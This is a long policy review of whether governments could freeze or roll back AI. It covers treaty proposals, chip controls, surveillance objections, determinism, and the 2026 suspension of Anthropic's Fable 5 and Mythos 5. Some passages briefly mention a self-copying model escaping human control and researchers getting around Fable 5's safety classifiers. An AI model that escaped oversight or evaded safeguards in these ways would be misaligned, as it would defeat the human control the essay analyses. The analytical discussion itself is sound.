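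According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two governments first declare where their chips are and pause all new training. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules. Chip factories may sell only to licensed customers, who need further permission to resell. The chips go into secure data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites", where each country's auditors can inspect the other's machines. Eventually, software on the chips lets either government stop them at any time. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

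The most important difference from the MIRI agreement is that AI keeps improving. From the early 2030s, the two governments limit how capable models may be and raise the limit together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans, and plan to spend roughly ten years using those systems to learn how to make stronger ones safe. Computing power grows enormously in the meantime. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives a cap that still lets chip production quadruple every year, and an American limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032.

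Plan A also stops companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, because nobody can add safeguards to a model once people have downloaded it. To keep power from concentrating in a few companies, the plan requires developers to publish their methods, so that anyone with enough licensed computing power can build a comparable model. One of Plan A's authors says the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on new open-weight models, in a discussion below *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the plan.

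Letting computing power grow makes the plan more attractive to businesses but more dangerous if it fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that if the deal collapsed, the race to superintelligence would restart with far more chips than before. There would also be a public collection of methods that governments had banned as too dangerous, and a country that broke the deal could use them at once. Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can disable the other's chips if the other cheats.

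That threat may not help with ordinary disagreements. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before one side starts destroying the other's chips. In one episode, American and Chinese regulators disagree about AI that learns on the job, and their presidents settle it by bargaining and threats. The plan's author replies that even this would be better than the current situation. Third countries may be a more serious problem for any design based on chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and would bargain for security guarantees and a share of the profits. Some of these countries have companies that are essential for making advanced chips, so Washington and Beijing could not simply tell them what to do.

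### Why both designs stop at a freeze

Neither design takes away AI that people already use. MIRI's draft lets owners run existing models, including those trained with more computation than it would allow in future. By MIRI's count, there were 50 to 100 such models in mid-2025. The draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below the current maximum, but unlike the draft, that treaty made navies scrap dozens of large warships. Plan A would not try to find existing open-weight models and remove them either, and it would eventually allow systems far stronger than today's.

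MIRI chose a freeze partly because it did not think the models of August 2025 were dangerous enough to justify stricter measures. Many of those models' weights were already public, so governments could not realistically stop people from using them, though they could prevent further large-scale training. Leaving existing services alone also means that governments give up less by joining and inspectors avoid the harder job of policing inference.

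Plan A aims to preserve AI's economic benefits as well as make it safe, and it expresses doubt that strict limits would last. Alexander points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026. He also expects secret projects and better technology to weaken any agreement within a few decades. This concern is stronger for a rollback, because governments would have to maintain it against people who remember what they lost and know how to rebuild it. The AI Futures Project still takes a stricter alternative, Plan S, seriously, and one author says it might even be better than Plan A.

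MIRI judges existing models safe enough, but that may not stay true for long. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a harmful successor, and warns that AI companies are racing to automate their own research. MIRI accepts that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training. If a model already in use met Barnett's definition, a freeze would no longer be enough by MIRI's reasoning.

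### What a general rollback would add

Governments would have to control inference to lower the general capability of the world's AI. Barnett describes how inspectors could do this, either by looking for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or by checking that chips run only approved models.

Governments would also have to control much smaller clusters. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s unregistered. Together, these chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory and could hold an entire leading open model. Barnett thinks that inspectors would need to monitor even clusters of this size, and that containing a dangerous model might be "prohibitively difficult".

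A cruder rollback would reduce the number of working chips, and MIRI's draft already contains much of what governments would need for that. They could order owners to switch chips off, limit how fast chips run and cap annual production. MIRI also considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories. A country that later broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much longer to stop it. MIRI decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing AI's benefits, since it thinks inspectors could track the chips and check their use.

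Cutting the number of chips would reduce total AI use more reliably than it would reduce the capability of the best AI available. Inspectors can find and switch off the huge data centres that serve hundreds of millions of people, but a criminal group with 16 chips and a saved copy of a strong open model could keep running it. Most people would lose access, while some of the users who worry governments most might keep it. Hidden chips would also become more valuable, because a secret stock that hardly matters while rivals own millions of chips could give a country a large advantage once those rivals had switched theirs off.

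The cut would still limit what small users could do. A group with 16 chips could not run thousands of copies at once and would have little computing power for long reasoning. If the most dangerous uses of AI need large amounts of inference, chip control would prevent them even where the weights are public. Barnett raises this possibility but does not claim to know how much computation such uses would take.

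### How governments could lose control

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. It sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to undo. The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and the paper does not estimate how likely each development is.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
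|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | Owners evade the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments lose track of new production | None |
| Training limits stop working | None | Training across many small sites; research bans fail | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain much more from longer running |
| Dangerous models | None | None | Someone develops one; someone releases one; a model that can run and copy itself without human help gets out |
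| Loss of political support | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; states will not enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change | None |

All five developments in the last column involve software or knowledge. States that refuse inspections could later accept them after a change of government or a frightening accident, but nobody can make researchers forget a better training method. Hardware falls between these two cases. Barnett thinks governments with enough political will could recover chips hidden in secret facilities, but chips spread among many owners might be impossible to recover.

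These developments can also make one another worse. If governments lose track of some chips, a cheaper training method becomes more dangerous because people can use it on unmonitored machines. If states refuse inspections, research bans may fail and someone may build a dangerous model. Those states could accept inspections later, but that might not undo the consequences.

Barnett is sympathetic to chip control, yet rates developing a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, even if the company that built it never releases it. Since nobody can prove that every copy is gone, other governments would have to monitor inference from then on. If the model could also spread by itself, even shutting down the global internet might not be enough. This is a strong argument for acting early, but it counts against the idea that governments could wait for a dangerous capability to appear and then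 use chip controls to reverse it.

Barnett recommends several steps that would keep the option open without halting AI now. Governments could require new chips to report their location and encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. They could also keep chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept inspections, and begin exchanging information with rivals. Nobody can tell in advance how much spread or progress would be too much, so Barnett advises governments to act before they see a clear warning.

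### Surveillance and the abuse of power

Critics object that governments could not control chips this tightly without intruding on everyone who uses them, and that whoever ran the system could abuse it. Uranium, which supporters often compare with AI chips, has only two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can guard a nuclear power station without watching the people who use its electricity. AI chips do many kinds of work, most of it harmless, and critics say nobody knows how to pick out the dangerous uses without invading everyone else's privacy. They also fear that a government already weakening democracy could use control over computing to make its power permanent, which might be as bad as the disaster the controls were meant to prevent.

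MIRI accepts that governments could misuse parts of its agreement, but argues that the present course is worse. It argues that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This reply will persuade people who already expect superintelligence soon. Someone who doubts that it is coming would be accepting a definite increase in government power to prevent something that might never happen.

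In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers the surveillance charge by comparing Plan A's rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes causes shortages, but it has not produced a police state, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer companies make them. An H100 costs around $40,000, so the rules would not normally affect people's phones and laptops.

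He adds that much of this regulation already exists. In January 2026, the US government began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and certify how well those customers protect the chips from theft. Alexander admits that the ban on new open-weight models would reduce freedom, and that governments might have to tax ordinary computers for a time if so many were produced that someone could secretly combine them to train AI. He also worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban but drop the rule that makes companies share their methods.

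The comparison works well for making and selling chips, where governments would mostly be inspecting large companies. It works less well once the chips are in use, because knowing where the chips are doesn't show a regulator what they are computing, whereas knowing where Xanax went covers most of what matters. *Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses on this problem. Under Plan A, governments would have physical access to the data passing through AI data centres, at a time when the authors expect almost all business and politics to rely on AI. The plan includes a promise that some services will keep no record of what users ask, but the strongest version of that promise covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, out of a possible 100 billion, and no mechanism would stop a government from dropping it.

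Alexander replies that companies already monitor conversations. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police. But this shows only that users have already lost some privacy to companies, and a government that can read the same conversations can also arrest people for them. In the discussion of the critique, one of Plan A's authors gives a better reply. He argues that surveillance would be worse in most of the alternatives, where fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would know less about how it was trained, and he says the plan could be changed to protect far more private use.

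The objection is stronger against a general rollback than against a freeze. To enforce a freeze, inspectors mainly have to tell training from inference, which they may be able to do from power use and cable speeds without reading anyone's messages. MIRI's controls on researchers, which have no equivalent in the regulation of Xanax, are more intrusive than its controls on chips. A general rollback would need much more surveillance, because inspectors would have to control inference and look for small clusters in universities, small firms and private homes. They could protect users' privacy by checking only which model was running, not what people asked it, but whoever kept the list of approved models would decide what AI everyone else could use.

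## The view that AI is too useful and too widespread to reverse

People who think governments could not roll back AI make two different arguments. Determinists hold that people always build and keep a technology this valuable, so chip controls could only delay the outcome. Others, who make no such claim about history, think too many people already know how to build AI for any government to limit who has it, and that trying would leave everyone less safe.

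### The determinist argument

Mechanize is a start-up that aims to automate all human work, and its founders have published the plainest statement of determinism. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is a different person from Peter Barnett of MIRI.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

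1. Inventions appear soon after the earlier inventions they depend on, whoever happens to be working on them.
2. Societies with the same problems arrive at much the same solutions, because there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
3. People can hold back a technology if something else does the job about as well and as cheaply. They cannot hold back one that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage.
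4. AI that could do any human job would give such an advantage in almost every industry.
5. People will therefore build it whatever anyone prefers, and restrictions can only delay it.

To support the first premise, the founders list inventions that two people made at almost the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, found the modern way to smelt aluminium in the same year, 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. The founders also estimate that there was enough computing power to train GPT-4 only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained it soon after, in 2022. For the second premise, they cite the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had developed separately for over 10,000 years but both had irrigated farms, cities laid out on grids, and standing armies.

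The third premise matters most for rollback. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, which they could replace with coal or gas. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and states have kept them despite long efforts to limit their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Barnett and colleagues explain the apparent exception of human cloning by arguing that it would take decades to give any country an advantage, so nobody has had much reason to hurry. The premise also fits the record of past withdrawals, in which users nearly always had a substitute or no longer needed one.

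But the essay is about whether people will build a technology. To argue that AI can't be rolled back, a determinist must also assume that people who could not resist building something will not give it up once they have it. This is plausible, because by then businesses and armies rely on it, but the essay's examples do little to support this assumption. Britain tried to keep its machines from foreigners and never stopped using them itself, and the American rules on encryption had a similar aim.

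Nuclear weapons are a better test, and the results are mixed. Only nine states have them, most of the countries that considered building a bomb dropped the idea, and South Africa destroyed its own. A determinist can fairly answer that these countries gave up nothing they still needed, since several relied on American protection and the threat to South Africa had faded. But this means that a country can give up a technology without a substitute if its relations with other states change. If a country wants AI mainly because its rivals have it, it would need AI much less once they gave theirs up.

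The founders also accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, which is a large concession because a rollback can be temporary.

### Replies to determinism

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI start-up Workshop Labs, says he thinks the argument is impossible to disprove. He complains that if people develop a technology early, determinists say it offered no decisive advantage, and if people leave one alone, they say it could not have mattered much. He also disputes the history. Mechanize's founders list the wheel among the inventions that civilisations made independently, but the Aztecs put wheels on toys and never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but Drago answers that they could still have used wheelbarrows or handcarts. Wheels are common in Mexico now, but if determinists can wait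 any number of centuries for a technology to arrive, no example could count against them.

This objection works well against the first two premises but less well against the third. Nobody near the Aztecs used carts either, so going without them did not put the Aztecs at a disadvantage against their neighbours. Determinists could also make the third premise testable by saying in advance which technologies give a quick advantage that nothing else gives.

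Drago's other main example is renewable energy. Governments subsidized wind and solar power when neither could compete with coal, and the subsidies helped make them cheap. He wants investors and engineers to do the same for AI that helps people work, so that it can compete with AI that replaces them. That would change the kind of AI people use without reducing the amount. The example is still relevant to rollback because it suggests that governments can help create a missing substitute, as they did when they restricted CFCs.

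In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects instead that the argument ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. If it did, past failures to control technology would be a poor guide to the future. This is a reason to doubt that the outcome is certain, but it does not show that coordination will improve in time to affect AI.

### Valuable technologies that people held back

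AI Impacts has looked for evidence on this question. Writing for the group, Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear dangerous AI should at least consider trying to stop anyone from building it. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* then began collecting cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger.

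| Technology | Estimated value at stake | What held it back | Had people used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1–10 billion a year | Climate scientists and activists opposed even small experiments | No |
| Nuclear power | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Bans, and safety rules that made American plants about ten times as expensive to build | Yes, widely |
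| Infecting volunteers on purpose to test covid vaccines | Many thousands of lives, and billions or trillions of dollars | Medical ethics, which review boards enforce | Yes, but rarely, and for other diseases |

These are rough estimates. The one for geoengineering, from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, is a projection of the yearly benefit by mid-century.

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists have the most influence early on. Few researchers studied geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, an eminent climate scientist, published a paper on it, and the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years. Regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Restrictions can also reinforce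 themselves. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper until about 1970, but then regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer of them, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

As Korzekwa points out, it is unclear who would have collected the money in these cases, and this is their main weakness. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell. Any one company or government may therefore have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. Korzekwa expects companies to find it easier to profit from AI than from nuclear power or geoengineering. AI is also well past the stage at which scientists' disapproval could discourage research, because many scientists have built careers on AI.

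For rollback, the last column of the table matters more than the sums of money. Most counterexamples to determinism are technologies that people never took up, such as geoengineering and human cloning, so they are weak evidence about giving one up. Drago also mentions Roman concrete, which went out of use for nearly two thousand years because builders lost the recipe, not because anyone decided to give it up. Nuclear power is the only one of these technologies that governments deliberately withdrew after it was in wide use. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and Germany in 2023. Both countries had other sources of electricity, so these cases do not contradict the determinists' third premise either.

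One advantage of withdrawing a technology over never starting it is that people may already have seen it do harm. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident, though it is hard to tell how much such events cause opposition and how much they give existing opponents something to point to.

Some supporters of restraint accept that historical precedents offer limited support for their case. Barnett and Scher write that the precedents for halting AI often involve technology with "modest short-term benefits", whereas AI will probably be extremely useful to economies and armies before it has to be halted. The benefits in those precedents were modest only in comparison with the alternatives, as with leaded petrol. Barnett and Scher's concession is about halting progress, but it applies even more strongly to a rollback, because people would lose benefits they already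 have.

### Limiting access, or preparing for wide access

Someone can reject determinism, the idea that technology determines its own future, and still think that AI cannot be rolled back. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, took this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) also disputes the assumption behind Mechanize's business that AI naturally leads to the replacement of human workers.

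Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation, their term for policies that try to limit how many parties can get powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, because many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. States and rich companies can easily afford to train a leading model, so keeping AI scarce would take more international cooperation than governments have ever managed. The rules would also have to get stricter over time, because better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training. Criminals would ignore the licences, and although inspectors might watch a few huge data centres, they could not watch every place able to train a model once training became cheap.

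Narayanan and Kapoor also think such limits do harm. If most software relied on a few approved models, one flaw could expose all of it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. A country that had put its effort into keeping AI scarce would also be poorly prepared if someone leaked a model's weights. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments invested in resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can track dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work regardless of where an attacker got advice.

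Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Resilience also has political problems, which its supporters acknowledge. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), by the same two researchers, acknowledges that the American government has done little to build it. Resilience needs legislators, agencies, hospitals and power companies to act together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the concern that this is already happening. It responds to Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and warns that restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies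 while doing little to fix weak computer systems.

In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear controls were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck in AI and expect rival states to match the best models within months. Supporters of chip control would answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss chips mainly in relation to American export controls, which they think can delay wide access to dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. But those controls restrict some countries while American companies keep improving their models and selling access to them. Their effect is weaker evidence about an agreement in which the United States and China both stopped developing better models, since there would then be no new leading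 models for others to match. The argument is stronger against a rollback than against a halt, because people would still have copies of the open-weight models that developers had already released.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold this position. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They accept that slowing down can gain valuable time, but they criticise both the AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and the industry critics who rely mainly on slowing AI progress.

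Their view depends on a forecast. *AI as Normal Technology* grants that if future AI were a superintelligence, limiting access to it would look appealing and might be necessary. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself by doing AI research. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing for this, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. The result is weak reassurance, because AI could greatly speed up a company's research long before it could write a good paper alone.

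### Giving up AI alone or together

Competition is the main reason to expect governments not to cooperate on a rollback. If one country switched off its AI, it would lose the benefits at once, while its rivals kept theirs and most of the danger remained. A company that withdrew its best model would lose customers to competitors. Barnett and Scher accept that an American halt would not be stable for long by itself, but think it could be useful as a first step, because such a large sacrifice would show that the United States was serious and give it time to negotiate.

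A law that binds every company can solve this problem within one country, but the outcome between countries depends on what each government wants. The table shows three possibilities for two rival states.

| What each state prefers | Likely result without an agreement | What an agreement would need |
|---|---|---|
| It would rather both had the capability than neither | Both keep it | No agreement is possible unless one of them changes its mind |
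| It would rather neither had it than both, but would most like to have it alone | Both keep it | Inspections, and penalties large enough to make cheating a bad bet |
| It would rather neither had it, even if it could have it alone | Both may keep it out of mistrust | Convincing proof that the other side has stopped |

Game theorists call the second case a prisoner's dilemma and the third a stag hunt. Most everyday uses of AI probably belong in the first case, since neither government would want to lose translation or medical software. Help with designing weapons may belong in the second. MIRI would put superintelligence in the third, because it believes an AI nobody could control would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. The competition argument is therefore much weaker if governments come to share MIRI's view of the danger.

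Even governments that wanted a rollback treaty would need a way to catch cheats in time. Barnett and Scher discuss a world in which states hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and conclude that each must be able to find and stop a rival's project before it produces a decisive advantage. Members of a rollback treaty would need the same ability, and they could have very little time to act. A country that broke a freeze would still have to train a new model, which takes weeks or months, but a country that broke a rollback could have kept a copy of an old model and would only need enough working chips to run it. The treaty would also have to include every country able to supply what members had given up, or cut off trade with those that stayed out, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members.

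How much a country would lose by acting alone also depends on how quickly AI brings benefits. Mechanize's founders expect any nation that refuses AI to fall far behind quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* gives a reason to doubt this, at least for the economy. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. If AI spreads similarly, a country could go without the newest models for a year or two with only modest economic losses. Hacking is different, as the same authors point out in their 2026 essay, because attackers can use a new model without waiting for organisations to change how they work. A government that gave up AI alone could therefore be exposed to better-equipped attackers long before its economy fell behind.

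## The view that single models and uses can be withdrawn but general capability cannot

Governments already withdraw AI, usually one product or one use at a time. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to shut down its two newest models, California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways, and the European Union banned apps that use AI to undress people in photographs. These cases are evidence against the view that AI can't be withdrawn. But they left the public with nearly as much AI as before, so they offer little evidence that a general rollback is possible.

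Supporters of the third view conclude that withdrawals at levels 1 and 2 are ordinary regulation and succeed or fail under the same six conditions as earlier withdrawals. They write mostly about what powers governments should have over a dangerous model and say little about the general level of AI capability.

### Proposals for a power to withdraw models

Anthropic is the most prominent company to argue that governments should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous AI releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this case in an essay published on 10 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would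 have to hire outside evaluators and test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, hacking, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

A government agency could fine a company or stop it from releasing more models if the company skipped the tests, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough access, or if the results showed a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. In extreme cases, the agency could make the company restrict a model that people were already using, which would be a level 1 rollback.

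Anthropic presents this power as one option among several and suggests ways to limit it. For example, the agency might have to go to court except in emergencies, when it could issue temporary orders that would lapse unless a judge upheld them. The rules would not cover a small firm running an open-weight model on its own servers. The second half of the framework aims to strengthen society's defences against biological and cyber attacks "wherever the capability originates", so Anthropic evidently does not expect controlling the largest developers to be enough.

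For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI did harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it, legal authority was mostly what was missing in cases of false information and economic damage, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means.

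Perez also examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully explains who should coordinate a shutdown or when the system may restart. AI systems have therefore been withdrawn, but rarely, and governments have often had to improvise.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

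Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

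At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order cited national security, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

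The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, this convinced them that users would soon unlock the model's hacking abilities.

Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had obtained nothing that other models could not produce. In its own tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws. The company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow problem, and said the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but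 said this order had not followed such a process.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported problem more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), so the restored model was slightly less useful than before.

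Observers disagreed about the government's motives. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and some experts saw the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether it was an attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

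Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a commentary by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the company had called its technology too dangerous for general release, then played down the bypass by saying that other public models could do the same. Both claims can be true, because the danger lay in the underlying model and the bypass unlocked only a little of what it could do. But Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a general way around AI companies' safeguards, so officials could reasonably worry about what users might unlock next, even if the first bypass was minor.

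There was more agreement about the procedure. The government has not published the order or stated its legal basis. Perez says that an executive order on AI signed earlier that month did not authorise this kind of action. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, criticised the administration's "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* opposes the licensing system that, in its view, Anthropic wants, and suggests that the episode may help the company get one. But it too asks Congress to replace this kind of intervention with clear legal standards.

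### How the suspension fits the six conditions

| Condition | Did it hold in June 2026? |
|---|---|
| Few holders | Yes. Customers and cloud companies could use the models only with Anthropic's permission |
| Available substitutes | Yes. Users still had Opus 4.8 and rival companies' models |
| Concentrated producers | Yes. One American company made both models |
| Verifiability | Yes. Anyone could see that the service was off, and the order did not require Anthropic to delete the weights |
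| Low economic dependence | Mostly. Fable 5 had been available for only three days |
| Shared perception of harm | No. Anthropic and many outside experts rejected the government's assessment |

The first five conditions explain why the withdrawal took only hours. Only one company held the model, so the government had to give its order to only that company. After three days, few businesses could have rebuilt their work around Fable 5, and those that had tried it could go back to an older model. The same order would have been more disruptive a year later. Mishcon de Reya advises companies to plan for losing an important model within 48 hours.

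The disagreement about harm helps explain why the suspension lasted only 19 days. The government did not need Anthropic's agreement to impose the order, but its public case rested on one reported weakness. Once the company had dealt with that weakness, the government had little reason to keep the models off the market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said the agreement to restore Fable 5 would strengthen American leadership in AI, and a long ban on one of the country's best models would have worked against that goal. A single case is not enough to determine how much each factor mattered.

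The comparison with encryption also shows how much it matters how many people hold a copy of the technology. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, recalled that the export limits on encryption had generally failed. Those limits had to control a file that users could hold, but an export rule worked on Fable 5 at once because the model was offered as a service and its users had no copy.

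The capability still existed while the public had no access, since Anthropic kept the weights and tested new safeguards on the model. When access returned, Bove writes, the situation was effectively what it had been before the government intervened. The public lost access to one of the most capable models for 19 days, but if Anthropic's tests were right, it did not lose access to the particular abilities that had alarmed officials.

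To remove those abilities, the government would also have had to withdraw Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and several other models. It could have given similar orders to Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could not have done much about Kimi K2.7, because Moonshot is a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". The suspension may have made a later withdrawal harder, since some users responded by moving to open-weight models that no company can switch off.

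### The European ban on nudification apps

The European Union has gone further by trying to remove one use of AI from every provider. Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude or sexual image. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to ban them after worldwide anger over images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

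Since 2 December 2026, nobody in the EU may sell or use an AI system to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). General-purpose image generators can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards against such images, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

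*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites still worked in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The only one that appeared to have closed was under Estonian law, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, and regulators may yet close more sites. But an unenforced ban is like "a speed limit without speed cameras", according to Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of such images.

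This case is almost the reverse of Fable 5. Nearly everyone agrees that the harm is real, and no important part of the economy depends on these apps. But many people have the capability, and some can use it without an AI company's permission. At least two of the sites said they were using Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief published before the ban applied, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found that most of the harm comes from small sites, often based outside the EU, while European law places its strongest duties on the largest platforms. They also wanted the new rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

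Checking compliance is also difficult. Many of the sites ask users to tick a box saying that the person in the photograph has agreed. To avoid using a real person's picture, Mantzarlis's team tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated one. None rejected it because of its content, but they might treat a photograph of a real person differently. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process images or set up a legal way to test the sites with photographs donated by volunteers.

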